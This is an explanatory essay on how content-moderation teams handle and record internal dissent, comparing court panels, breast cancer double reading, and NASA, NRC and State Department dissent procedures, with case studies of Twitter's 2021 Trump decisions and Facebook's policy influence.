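The boards Stark observed usually settled disagreements by asking the researcher for changes, and seldom by voting a study down. Members drew on personal experience as well as expertise, and the minutes recorded the result as the view of "the board". Asking for changes works well when a study has a fixable problem, such as a confusing consent form, but less well for a disputed threat. If half of a team thinks the town hall post is a joke and half thinks it is a plan, they might compromise on a week's suspension. That would be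 unfair if the post was a joke, and would do almost nothing to prevent arson if it was a plan.

### Why judges keep quiet

Federal appeal judges in the United States usually sit in panels of three. They have their jobs for life and belong to a profession that respects dissent, so they are better placed than most people to disagree openly. Yet in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011), Epstein, Landes and Posner (himself an appeal judge) found a dissent in only 80 of 1,025 published appeal decisions, or about 8%. At the Supreme Court, 62% of decisions had a dissent.

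A larger court has more people who might disagree. If each judge independently has a 90% chance of favouring one side, a panel of three will split 27% of the time and a panel of nine 61% of the time. The larger panel would have roughly double the dissent rate, but the actual difference is almost eightfold. The Supreme Court also chooses its cases, and many had already divided other courts, so the comparison can't prove that appeal judges hide their disagreement.

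Comparisons among the appeal courts are more convincing. Judges dissented less in courts with heavier caseloads and in courts with fewer judges, where the same people sit together more often and have more reason to stay on good terms. Epstein and colleagues call this "dissent aversion". Writing a dissent takes time and annoys colleagues, who have to answer it. Majority opinions were about 20% longer when someone dissented, and other judges rarely cited the dissents.

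A low dissent rate can therefore hide a lot of disagreement. In one of their examples, a court has six judges appointed by each party. A judge who sits with two from the other party disagrees with them in 40% of cases but writes a dissent in only a quarter of those. Across all cases, a judge would disagree in about 33%, but the public would see a dissent in only about 8%.

Dissent aversion can also give a determined minority more influence. If one judge feels strongly and the other two don't, one of those two may change sides to avoid the trouble of a dissent. The panel then follows the judge who cares most, who may not have the best argument.

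Reviewers risk more by disagreeing than judges do, because they can lose their jobs over a low accuracy score. But a reviewer working alone can disagree by clicking a different button, which takes far less effort than writing a legal opinion. The pressure to agree is greatest in a meeting, particularly with a manager in the room, so the votes reviewers cast beforehand probably show how far they disagree better than what they say in the meeting.

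### Two readers and an arbitrator

Breast cancer screening is the closest parallel to frontline review. The work is repetitive, and fewer than one in a hundred women screened has cancer. In England, two people separately read each mammogram (breast X-ray) and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group decides, a step the programme calls arbitration.

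*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) followed 805,206 women through this process:

| Who decides | Women recalled |
|---|---|
| The first reader alone | 4.76% |
| Either reader | 6.19% |
| Both readers, with arbitration | 4.08% |

The second reader alone spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers, or 9%. Double reading with arbitration therefore found more cancers than a single reader and recalled fewer women. The comparison is slightly artificial, because the first readers knew a colleague would also look and might have been more careful alone. The additional cancers also tended to be smaller and less aggressive, and some might never have harmed anyone.

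Without arbitration, a second reader finds more cancers but also produces more false positives. In a Dutch screening programme that recalled a woman if either reader wanted to, the second reader found 82 more cancers among 99,013 women and recalled another 530 women who didn't have cancer (*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*). Taylor and Potts (2008) concluded in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection* that arbitration reduces recalls, though the effect varied considerably between studies.

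In Norway's breast screening programme, two readers each score a case from 1 to 5. If either gives it 2 or more, they discuss it and bring in a third reader if they can't agree. Figures in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) imply that the programme found cancer in 16% of the women whom both readers had flagged with a score of 2 or more, but in only 2% of those whom one had flagged. A split vote was much weaker evidence of cancer than a unanimous one, as in the earlier arithmetic about panels of three. But split votes were so common that they still accounted for 23% of the cancers found.

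The researchers also followed the women whom the readers had disagreed about but cleared after discussion. Over the next two years, before their next screening, about 3.9 per 1,000 of these women developed cancer, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 of those whom both readers had cleared at once. Disagreement therefore predicted a higher risk of cancer even after the readers had resolved it. A trust and safety team could apply this by rechecking, after a month or two, accounts that it cleared only after reviewers disagreed.

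Arbitration can resolve only the disagreements that reviewers express. In some English breast screening centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, and in others the computer hid it. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared the two arrangements using data on 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted a recall, the second disagreed 39% of the time if the decision was hidden and 33% if it was visible. Some second readers were apparently going along with the first, and those cases could skip arbitration. Centres that hid the decision recalled slightly fewer women and found about the same number of cancers. Part of the difference in recalls may come from the centres themselves, because first readers in those centres also recalled fewer women.

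Arbitrators can also be too quick to dismiss a dissenter. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with Google's AI in a study of 50,000 past cases. Before arbitration, the human and the AI together flagged 32% of the cancers that had appeared between screenings, while two humans had flagged 15%. Arbitration reduced these figures to 9% and 6%, removing most of the AI's advantage.

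The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, but they also rejected 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms, so simple prejudice against it doesn't explain their decisions. They could compare a woman's mammograms with her earlier ones, which the AI didn't analyse. The AI marked suspicious areas, but in 36 of the 84 overruled cases that the researchers could check, it had marked the wrong place. It also didn't explain its marks, and Meta's specialists face the same problem when a case reaches them without the first reviewer's reasons.

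Breast cancer screening programmes are testing whether every case needs two readers. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI sent some mammograms to one reader and others to two, according to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were found with AI and 1.76 with ordinary double reading, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). Facebook's CLARA saved reviews in a similar way.

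### Why reviewers rarely learn who was right

Screening programmes can measure all this because they eventually find out who had cancer. If the readers miss a woman's cancer, she will usually develop symptoms or test positive at the next screening, and a national registry can link the diagnosis to the readers' original scores.

Content reviewers rarely get an answer like this. If a company deletes a threat and nothing happens, the deletion may have helped or the threat may have been a joke. If it leaves the threat up and an assault follows, the police may never connect the two, and even if they do, they have no routine way to tell the reviewer. When an appeal reverses a decision, the reviewer learns only that someone else judged the case differently. Some cases, such as the McCain jokes, have no right answer for later events to reveal.

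Some kinds of abuse produce evidence later, as when fraud victims complain to their banks or people try to recover stolen accounts. A company could check disputed accounts six months after deciding to leave them alone and compare them with accounts that every reviewer had cleared, much as the Norwegian researchers did.

Police referrals could provide feedback too, if officers told the company what they found. But the company would learn nothing about the users it had decided not to report, unless one of them made the news. And if police visited a user and found nothing, and no attack followed, the company couldn't tell whether the user was harmless or had been deterred by the visit.

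## How disagreement is recorded, and what happens to those who disagree

A company can recheck the accounts its reviewers disagreed about only if it recorded those disagreements at the time.

### What a case record leaves out

Companies rarely publish their internal case records, but their public explanations indicate some of what the records contain. Meta evidently records the sequence of decisions, since it could give the Oversight Board the sequence for Hun Sen's speech. Its reviewers also record the category of violation but don't have to give their reasons, as with the newspaper post about the Taliban. Reddit's moderators also left no readable reason for most comments.

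Users may not even be told which specific rule was enforced against them. The Oversight Board asked Meta to always tell them, and later rated the recommendation as only partly implemented.

A company can also lose the record of a disagreement after its software has counted every vote. If three reviewers split two to one and the company saves only the word "violation", a later reader can't tell the case from a unanimous one. Anyone who uses the saved decisions to train a classifier or judge an appeal will treat both cases as equally certain, although a split vote is much weaker evidence.

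A record of disagreement matters more when a superior overrules the people who reviewed the case. OpenAI's letter to the Canadian government left out the internal debate over Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, though the company may have a record of it. If it doesn't, anyone reconstructing the debate will have to rely on chat messages and the memories of people who now know how the case ended.

### A fuller record of one post

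Suppose two frontline reviewers and an investigator disagree about the user who wrote that someone should burn down the town hall. A manager decides the case. An ordinary record might contain only "Post deleted: violent threat". A more useful one would look something like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts seen | The caption, a week of photographs of the building's back doors, no earlier violations |
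| Facts missing | The user's private messages |
| Judgments before discussion | Chance of a real plan: reviewer A 5%, reviewer B 20%, investigator 25% |
| Point in dispute | Whether to tell the police (all three would delete the post) |
| Decision | Delete the post, no referral |
| Who decided | The duty manager, against the advice of reviewer B and the investigator |
| Manager's reason | No date, no accomplice, no mention of fuel |
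| Dissent, in the investigator's words | "Nobody needs a week of photographs of the doors to make a joke" |
| What would reopen the case | A post about fuel, or about when the building is empty |
| Check after 14 days | The user runs a local history page and is photographing every old door in town |

The list of facts protects the manager as well as the dissenters. If the town hall had burned down, everyone reading the file would have known about the fire, and the list would have shown them what the manager knew at the time. Reviewers need to record their judgments before the discussion because those who come to agree with the manager may honestly forget that they once disagreed.

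The investigator was wrong about the doors, but a 25% estimate was not a prediction that the user would burn anything down. One case can't show who has better judgment. Suppose a team clears 200 accounts suspected of fraud, and the majority puts the chance of fraud at 5% for each account while the dissenters put it at 30%. The majority should expect about 10 of the accounts to be used for fraud, and the dissenters about 60. If the real number is 50, the team should listen to the dissenters more often. Comparing estimates with outcomes this way works for scams and repeated harassment, which are common enough to count, but not for mass shootings, which are too rare.

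### The minutes of Facebook's policy forum

Facebook has published something close to a record of internal dissent, though it covers rules rather than individual cases. Its *Product Policy Forum Minutes* (2018) describes a meeting every two weeks at which policy staff from 11 offices discussed rule changes with lawyers, counterterrorism specialists, product managers, communications staff and others. Staff either gave a "heads up" to introduce a problem or made a recommendation after collecting data and outside advice.

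The 2019 discussion of cultural nudity shows how the minutes record objections. Someone pointed out that the examples came from places like India and sub-Saharan Africa, and asked about the Nordic countries. The reply was that local teams had raised ice bathing in Finland, and that the staff wanted a definition that would exclude sunbathing in Florida. Another participant thought the exception would be hard to defend because it was hard to define. A third asked about consent, which the presenters conceded was "a big one". A participant then concluded that the forum wasn't ready to adopt the recommendation and that the staff would go "back to the drawing board".

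Colleagues objected to a proposal, it failed, and outsiders could read why in the minutes Facebook published. But the minutes omit the participants' names and any vote. The remark that ended the matter is labeled only "Comment", although the speaker evidently had the authority to send a recommendation back. The minutes also don't include a date for returning to the question or the name of anyone responsible for doing so.

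A decent reason to leave names out of the published minutes is that employees would probably object less if a reporter could quote them the following week. The company could still keep the names in a private version. Even without names, publication may have led employees to object less, since people who know that outsiders will read the minutes can save their bluntest objections for private conversations.

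Facebook promised to post the minutes after every forum, and in January 2022 it added a note directing readers to its Transparency Center, but it is unclear whether Meta still publishes them. For individual posts, the nearest public equivalent is an Oversight Board decision, which sometimes includes the minority's view.

### NASA's Formal Dissent

Some government agencies have written procedures for employees who think a decision is wrong. NASA (2020) lets its staff agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or raise a "Formal Dissent", which takes the disagreement to higher management. The two sides must first write down the facts they agree on, then their positions, reasons and recommendations, and present these jointly to the next level up. A dissenter who loses can appeal, one level at a time, as far as NASA's Administrator. A manager who rejects a dissent must give reasons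 to the dissenter and to the managers above. NASA forbids retribution but sets no deadline for an answer.

Trust and safety teams could copy the joint statement of facts right away, and it would help an investigator and a lawyer see where they actually disagree.

NASA dissenters also get help from outside the project. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew, NASA gave some engineers and safety staff a separate chain of command and funding. Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, explain that these "technical authorities" should seek out people who may disagree, guide them through the procedure and make sure someone documents the result. Their slides also warn of "churn", in which people hold up a decision by threatening to file a dissent or, more often, keep fighting a project's decision to accept a risk without ever filing one.

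The procedure had a hard test in 2024, when NASA had to decide whether two astronauts could safely return from the International Space Station in Boeing's faulty Starliner capsule. According to The Space Review, there were rumours of heated debates and formal dissents, but officials said there was nothing to dissent from because they had not yet reached a consensus. This is a weakness in the procedure, because objections are most likely to change managers' minds before they have decided. NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, did say that he was trying to combat "organizational silence", even if that slowed the decision.

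Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that an independent investigation blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as the hardware. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) saw many of the same problems that he and two colleagues had found in the Columbia disaster, where technical experts had struggled to express dissent or share bad news. NASA had spent two decades improving its procedure between Columbia and Starliner.

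### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, lets staff object before or after a decision. NRC guidance distinguishes a "non-concurrence", an objection to a draft, from a "differing professional opinion", which challenges a settled position. Both employees and contractors can file a differing opinion. Under a directive from the NRC (2015), it can concern technical, legal or policy questions, including administrative ones.

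A panel of at least three people studies the differing opinion and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The person who filed it can nominate one member. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* criticises this arrangement for preventing the dissenter's sympathisers from forming a majority. But a single sympathiser can ensure that the panel hears the argument properly, and in the experiment with airline pilots, groups did much better when even one member preferred the right candidate. In one 2017 NRC case, the panel reported on 5 June, the manager decided on 28 June, and the NRC published the dissents, the report and the decision the next month.

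The procedure was slow, though. A non-concurrence used to take 59 business days, and the NRC aimed to resolve a differing opinion in 135, or about six months, but didn't always do so. It introduced a "rapid resolution process" in a directive approved in July 2023 (NRC (2023)), and in March 2026 it cut the targets to 11–15 business days for a non-concurrence and 11–21 for a differing opinion. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency now ranks each dissent by its importance to safety, checks whether it has already answered the same objection, and frees the assigned staff from other work. Two trial cases took 7.5 business days on average.

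Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said the changes would not make reviews less thorough. Two cases are too few to tell whether he is right. Freeing staff from other work is an obvious improvement, but ranking dissents by importance is riskier, because people often disagree about how important a problem is. A manager who already thinks a danger is minor may give little time to someone who thinks it is serious.

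### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department created its Dissent Channel during the Vietnam War. Berndt and Holzer recount in *The State Department Dissent Channel* that in November 1970 more than 50 diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia. Someone leaked it, and President Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the department fire them all. The department did not comply, and the following year it established a right to dissent. By 1972 it had a formal channel for exercising it.

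The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) lets employees who are US citizens write to the department's leaders about foreign policy without a supervisor's approval. Foreign staff, contractors and retired employees can't use the channel. The Policy Planning Staff, an office that advises the Secretary of State, must acknowledge a message within two working days and normally send a proper reply within 30 to 60. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State’s “Dissent Channel”* gives the same times.

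The department's formal rules protect dissenters strongly. The department can discipline or dismiss anyone who retaliates against a dissenter or reveals the dissenter's identity to unauthorised people, and managers can't hold a dissent against an employee in a performance evaluation. Legal protection is less certain. POGO's *Stifling Dissent* notes that whistleblower statutes don't always cover disagreements about policy, and that the federal office that protects whistleblowers says it is "untested" whether the statutes cover the use of a dissent channel.

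Berndt and Holzer say that dissents sent through the US State Department's Dissent Channel have changed policies and timetables, and have influenced how leaders thought about a problem years later. Both worked for the department, and Holzer had helped run the channel. Their recent examples are classified, so outsiders can't check them. The best-known early dissent, a 1971 telegram from the US consulate in Dhaka about killings by the Pakistani army, didn't change American policy.

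The channel also depends on the goodwill of whoever is in charge. In 2025, ten officers used it to oppose the dismantling of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that they later won an award for the message, and also published a complaint that the Secretary of State had publicly denied its existence. AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*, citing The New York Times, reports that training for new employees no longer mentions the channel.

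The main differences between the procedures are:

| | NASA | NRC, differing opinion | State Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Staff, and contractors where their contracts apply the policy | Employees and contractors | Employees who are US citizens |
| Who answers | Successive levels of management | A senior manager, after a panel reports | Policy Planning Staff |
| Time limit | None | Target of 11–21 business days | Normally 30–60 working days |
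| Protection | Ban on retribution | Ban on retaliation | Ban on reprisals, confidentiality, no mention in evaluations |
| Use | No public count found in its policy | Ten or fewer a year, including objections to drafts | Almost nine a year from 1972 to 2017 |

A social media company that copied the State Department's rule on contractors would bar most of the people who see a post first from formally dissenting. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, so only ten dissents could mean that staff settle nearly everything informally, as King and Holzer both recommend, or that most people who disagree think a formal dissent isn't worth the trouble.

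### Sending the dissent up with the decision

The State Department has a more modest procedure that would suit a trust and safety team better. Many State Department decisions need approval from several offices. Its *Action and Clearance Procedures* (2023) requires an office that disagrees to give its reasons, and the offices must try to settle the matter. If they fail, the superior who makes the final decision must receive both positions in writing, sometimes in a single "split memorandum".

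The dissent is included with the proposal, so nobody has to be brave enough to start a special procedure. The officials who approved the Challenger launch would have learned from a memo like this that the engineers still objected. At an AI company, whoever decides would see the investigators' case for calling the police and the lawyers' case against it on the same page. Two paragraphs can take ten minutes to write, whereas even the NRC's new target of 11 business days is far too long for a threat that might be imminent.

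The department also limits consultation to avoid delays. Only offices with a substantial interest have to approve a proposal, and the office in charge can send it up without waiting for one that is delaying it. In an emergency, the office in charge can skip the usual approvals if it promptly tells the offices it left out.

### Reasons not to write it down

Companies benefit from recording the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself. Headquarters can search written reasons for local precedents it doesn't know about. A reviewer whose dissent later becomes the official reading can ask the auditor to remove the mark against them. A user who appeals can get an answer to the actual objection.

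Company lawyers may still prefer that disagreements not be written down, because in an American civil lawsuit each side can make the other hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. If an investigator recommends in a note that the company call the police, the company doesn't, and a shooting follows, the note becomes key evidence for the plaintiffs.

Avoiding formal records doesn't remove the legal risk, because employees argue in chat messages and emails, which can also be obtained in discovery. A company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve the records it has, and copying a lawyer into an ordinary moderation decision doesn't automatically make it confidential. A careful record can also help the defence. Negligence cases depend on whether someone took reasonable care, and a manager who gave a sensible reason at the time is easier to defend than one who gave none. The fear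 of written records still has some basis, since jurors who know that eight people died may find no reason sensible enough. It is unknown how often this fear changes what trust and safety staff write.

Berndt and Holzer argue that leaks turn a dissent into a political weapon and undermine the State Department's dissent channel for everyone else, because most people who use it want to persuade the Secretary of State in private. A company could guard against leaks by limiting who can open a file. This would also protect privacy, since a file on a disputed account may quote a stranger's most private conversations. The record can describe the evidence and link to it rather than quote it, and the company can delete the link when it deletes the conversation.

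A serious objection to recording reasons for every decision is the time it takes. Miguel, the moderator in Phoenix, made about 1,500 decisions a week, and a one-minute note on each would have taken 25 hours. Notes on only the 8% or so that an auditor might dispute would have taken two hours. He couldn't have known in advance which decisions those would be, but software can prompt for a reason once a second reviewer disagrees.

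People may also write to protect themselves. Chris Gray looked for decisions he could justify to an auditor, and reviewers who must give reasons could easily copy phrases from the rulebook. An investigator can do the same by objecting every time the company decides against calling the police. They will have been right whenever something terrible happens, but managers will soon stop reading the objections. Asking for a probability discourages routine objections a little, because someone who writes 30% on every case will turn out to be wrong about most of them. The State Department's ban on using dissents in evaluations should also help, since people have less need to protect themselves when their dissents can't count against them.

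### The cost of speaking up

A good form is of little use if reviewers think filling it in will damage their careers, and they can think so without being openly threatened. The prospect of a poor performance review may have been enough to deter the moderators who stopped raising doubts about ages in sexual images.

Management can also fail to explain itself to staff. Around the time of the dispute over "HarbuDarbu", some YouTube employees complained that they no longer received explanations of difficult decisions, which the company denied. Employees who don't know why they lost an argument can't tell whether management weighed their evidence or ignored it, and some will assume it was ignored. A log of decisions and reasons that staff could read would have largely settled whether the complaint was accurate.

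In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust" and saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety and feared that the way it communicated their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

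Earlier that year OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Outsiders, and probably most OpenAI employees, can't determine the motive in either case. An employee with a mortgage may therefore decide not to object to the next decision, even if the company's account is true.

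Unspoken disagreement is hard to measure because a team that records no dissents in a year may agree about everything or may be afraid to object, and its files will look the same either way. An anonymous survey could ask employees whether they had disagreed with a decision and kept quiet, and why. The NRC did something similar when it collected its staff's concerns about the dissent procedures and drafted changes to address the most common ones. A company could also check for retaliation by comparing dissenters' later promotions and departures with those of colleagues in similar jobs. With only a handful of dissenters a year, it would take a long time to detect any but the most blatant cases.

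## Who makes the final decision inside the company

Dissent can change a decision only if it reaches the person who makes the decision, and employees don't always know who that is. OpenAI has still not said publicly who decided not to report Jesse Van Rootselaar. Outsiders know much more about how Twitter dealt with Donald Trump in January 2021, because a congressional committee questioned Twitter staff under oath and the company's next owner released their messages.

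### The possible deciders

Each of the people who might have the last word has useful knowledge and some reason to lean one way:

| Who decides | What they bring | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|
| A named individual, such as a head of trust and safety | Experience of many similar cases, speed | Fear of personal blame, and no colleague with the power to correct a blind spot |
| A committee | Several kinds of knowledge | Members defend their departments and can hide behind the group |
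| The policy team | Knowledge of the rules and past decisions | Attachment to rules it wrote, and its members' own politics |
| Lawyers | Knowledge of legal duties and likely lawsuits | The company is their client, so harm to strangers may count for less |
| Public affairs staff | Knowledge of governments, local politics and the press | They need good relations with officials, who may be the users in question |
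| The chief executive | Authority over the whole company | Revenue, personal dealings with politicians, little time for the case |

Public affairs staff are often called the "public policy" team, but they are separate from the policy team that writes the rules for users.

These conflicts don't always influence decisions in the expected direction. OpenAI's lawyers stressed the harm a police visit can do, while Twitter's lawyers asked staff to prepare a stricter rule on threats. A committee won't necessarily correct for the conflicts either, since a vote among a lawyer, a lobbyist and a product manager adds little if all three fear the same senator.

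### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it can be hard to say who is morally responsible for the result, even when it is plainly bad.

The same thing can happen at a platform. Suppose a company leaves the town hall post up and the building burns down. The contractor who cleared the post had thirty seconds and saw only the caption. The outsourcing firm set that pace to meet its contract. The policy team never heard that reviewers were struggling with "someone should", because the firm's managers discouraged questions. The executive who cut the number of investigators never saw the post. Each of them can truthfully say that someone else could have prevented the fire.

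Thompson wanted to ask what each person contributed, whether they knew or should have known what might follow, and whether they were free to act differently. He rejected automatically blaming whoever is at the top, because that may punish a person who couldn't have known, and blaming the organisation as a whole, because that excuses every individual. By his test, the contractor bears little blame. The executive may bear a lot, because anyone who cuts the number of investigators should expect reviewers to miss things. The policy team's share depends on whether it ever tried to find out how reviewers were using its rule.

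### Twitter's unapproved rule

Anika Collier Navaroli was the most senior expert on Twitter's US safety policy team in January 2021, according to the Government Accountability Project's *Twitter Whistleblower Anika Collier Navaroli to Testify at House Oversight Hearing* (2023). She gave her fullest account in the January 6th Committee's *Deposition of J. Smith* (2022), in which she testified under a false name to congressional staff investigating the attack on the US Capitol.

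Navaroli's team wrote the rules on violence and abuse and assessed the hardest cases, but it could only make recommendations. Her manager could approve the less controversial ones. Del Harvey, the vice president for trust and safety, decided more prominent cases. Any action against Trump needed the approval of Vijaya Gadde, the chief legal officer, and Jack Dorsey, the chief executive. Dorsey didn't have to approve action against other heads of state. Navaroli's team couldn't open Trump's account in the company's internal tool, and she understood that trying to do so set off an alarm.

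Twitter's global head of site policy would normally have made the first decision on an escalated case, but the company had fired the person in that post in the summer of 2020 and hadn't filled it. Navaroli's manager was new and, she said, had been hired to manage people rather than policy.

In a debate that September, Trump told the Proud Boys, a far-right group, to "stand back and stand by". Twitter's lawyers asked the safety team to prepare for such language on the site. By early November the team had drafted a rule against "coded incitement to violence", which covered phrases such as "locked and loaded" and "civil war" when the context suggested a threat. A simple program collected more than 500 tweets containing these phrases, while the team normally reviewed about five tweets a day. The team found that most of the tweets it checked broke the draft rule. Navaroli told Harvey that if the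 tweets stayed up, people would start shooting each other.

Harvey refused to remove the tweets. She suggested that someone who wrote "locked and loaded" might be at home, ready to defend themselves. Navaroli had not seen the phrase used that way in the hundreds of tweets she had read, and said the team could have written an exception for it. Former committee investigators write in Just Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation* that only a small fraction of the tweets contained the phrase, so Harvey's objection was no reason to keep the rest.

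Other arguments against the draft were stronger. The rule would have been secret, and the team recommended against giving users a strike for breaking a rule they couldn't have known about. Twitter also adopted different guidance for protests after the election, under which it would remove a tweet saying "Get locked and loaded. You know what to do" and give its author a strike. The guidance covered fewer phrases than the draft but carried harsher penalties. Navaroli's team kept asking what to do about the other phrases, until her manager replied that Twitter had no coded incitement policy, "full stop".

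Twitter later gave the committee a timeline of its efforts to prevent violence, which included the team's work on the draft. Navaroli called that entry inaccurate because Harvey and her manager had ordered her not to remove anything under the rule.

### "Stop the insurrection"

On 5 January 2021 Navaroli asked again for permission to use the draft, and a manager in Europe refused. She also asked who would make decisions the next day. The European manager would go offline at about noon Washington time. After that, staff were to ask a manager who had been at Twitter for perhaps a month and had no training in its policies.

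The next morning Navaroli found that her manager had permanently suspended a user for coded incitement, over what she remembered as jokes and memes. Twitter had told her it had no rule against coded incitement, and nobody had ever proposed permanent suspension as the penalty.

That afternoon the manager told Navaroli and a colleague to "stop the insurrection" and to find a way to suspend Trump. Navaroli pointed to a tweet showing a fallen barricade and urging people to go to that part of the Capitol. Her team had found no violation, but a lawyer had asked for a second look. The manager shrugged. Navaroli said somebody had to decide, and she set the threshold for removal herself.

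She then wrote guidance based largely on the blocked draft. Lawyers reviewed it, and she believed Harvey did too. It went out to moderators around the world in less than two hours. Twitter's leaders had kept the decision to themselves for two months, then left it to an employee who was only supposed to make recommendations.

That evening Twitter made Trump delete three tweets and locked his account temporarily. Navaroli had sketched an early argument for suspending him, but she learned of the decision when the public did.

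### From no violation to a ban

On 8 January, Trump was tweeting again. He wrote that the 75 million people who had voted for him would have a "giant voice" in the future, and then that he would not attend Joe Biden's inauguration. Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022, later gave journalists access to the staff's messages from that day. According to Fox News, one employee wrote, "I think we'd have a hard time saying this is incitement." Navaroli replied that she saw no clear or coded incitement either, according to the Washington Times (2022). Within 90 minutes, Gadde asked whether the tweets might be coded incitement, according to the conservative site RedState (2022).

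Navaroli described the next few hours in her testimony. Yoel Roth, who ran a separate team responsible for election misinformation and had no authority over hers, asked her team for a written assessment. The team's draft, which found no violation, reached Dorsey and Gadde without the team's knowledge. The team then wrote a second assessment under a different rule, against glorifying violence. This time they considered the attack two days earlier and what people were still posting, and recommended a permanent ban.

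Harvey was sceptical. She said reasonable minds could differ, and suggested they let Trump tweet and see what happened. Navaroli asked whether she wanted more blood on her hands. Harvey told her to find evidence that people were planning a second attack, and the team found people replying to Trump's tweet with calls for action on 17 January. Twitter's head of legal added material, Dorsey asked for changes, and at 6:21 p.m. Harvey announced the ban to the team. Navaroli had already stopped work for the day, expecting the leadership to reject her recommendation.

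Harvey copied the assessment into a new document without its editors' names before sending it up. This may have protected them, since anyone publicly linked to the ban could expect threats. But Navaroli, a central participant, never saw the final version and doesn't know what Dorsey changed or who wrote the reasons for the ban.

### Two readings of the ban

Bari Weiss, one of the journalists who published the messages, saw the ban as an example of "the power of a handful of people at a private company". The Washington Examiner says that executives pushed staff to look for coded language until they had a justification. Another instalment of the same project, *The Removal of Donald Trump* (2022), accuses senior executives of violating their own policies. Navaroli (2023) also told Congress that executives "bent and broke their own rules", but she meant that they did so to protect Trump.

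Some of Navaroli's own testimony supports Weiss. When her manager asked her on 6 January to find a way to suspend Trump, she asked what for, because he wasn't saying anything he hadn't always said. Employees were also demanding a ban, and more than 300 signed an open letter. When staff turn to a second rule because the first doesn't justify a ban, they seem to be looking for a pretext.

But it also looks like an ordinary second review. Navaroli said her team often wrote several assessments of a hard case, and that lawyers often suggested another rule. A tweet can glorify violence without inciting it, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Navaroli also said that she pressed for the ban on 8 January while Harvey, the head of trust and safety, resisted it. This suggests that the executives either hadn't yet decided on a ban or hadn't told Harvey.

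There is stronger evidence that Twitter had protected Trump earlier. In 2019 he tweeted that several Democratic congresswomen should "go back" to the places they came from. Twitter's rules gave almost the same words as an example of abuse against immigrants, so Navaroli's team recommended a warning notice on the tweets. Harvey wrote her own assessment and found no violation. According to Navaroli, Harvey suggested that Trump might have meant the women should learn about politics abroad and bring the lessons home.

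Navaroli called that absurd. Trump had in fact written, "Then come back and show us how it is done," so Harvey had a basis for saying that he mentioned a return. But three of the four women Trump was attacking were American by birth and had no other country to go back to. Twitter then removed the phrase from its policy, according to Navaroli's testimony in Michigan Public (2023). That is hard to explain if Harvey was right, because Twitter had no need to delete an example that the tweets didn't fit.

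Navaroli thought Twitter valued Trump as its biggest attraction and feared Republican accusations of bias. Just Security reports that staff who wanted bold action met political resistance more often than financial resistance. The committee's investigators had expected to find that platforms were protecting their profits.

Twitter could err in both directions, because its staff was liberal and an executive was afraid of looking liberal. ProMarket's *What's in the Twitter Files* (2023) notes that both parties could send Twitter tweets to review, but the journalist Matt Taibbi thought the left had more ways to complain because most of the staff were liberal. Roth, Gadde and Navaroli testified to the House Oversight Committee in February 2023, mainly about Twitter's decision to block a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop before the 2020 election. Roth said that "with limited information,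 Twitter made a mistake", according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From House Hearing on Twitter’s Suppression of Hunter Biden Laptop*.

Navaroli told the January 6th Committee that Twitter put a notice on Trump's tweet "when the looting starts, the shooting starts" for hateful conduct, but the notice cited the rule against glorifying violence. This is a small memory error about one of many tweets, though it is a good reason to trust the messages written at the time over her account when the two conflict.

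### Lobbyists and executives at Facebook

For years, the people who wrote Facebook's content rules and the people who lobbied governments reported to the same executive, Joel Kaplan. The Wall Street Journal described one result in August 2020. Facebook's safety staff had concluded that the company should ban T. Raja Singh, a politician from India's ruling party, over his posts about Muslims. Ankhi Das, Facebook's top public affairs executive in India, opposed the ban and told staff that punishing the party's politicians would hurt the company's business there. Facebook confirmed that Das had raised the political risk but said this wasn't the only reason Singh kept his account. It banned him a few weeks after the article.

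Senior executives also helped American publishers. *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023) found that Facebook's leaders personally stopped the company from demoting right-wing publishers that had received too many strikes from fact-checkers. Staff of the January 6th Committee wrote the report, but the committee never adopted it.

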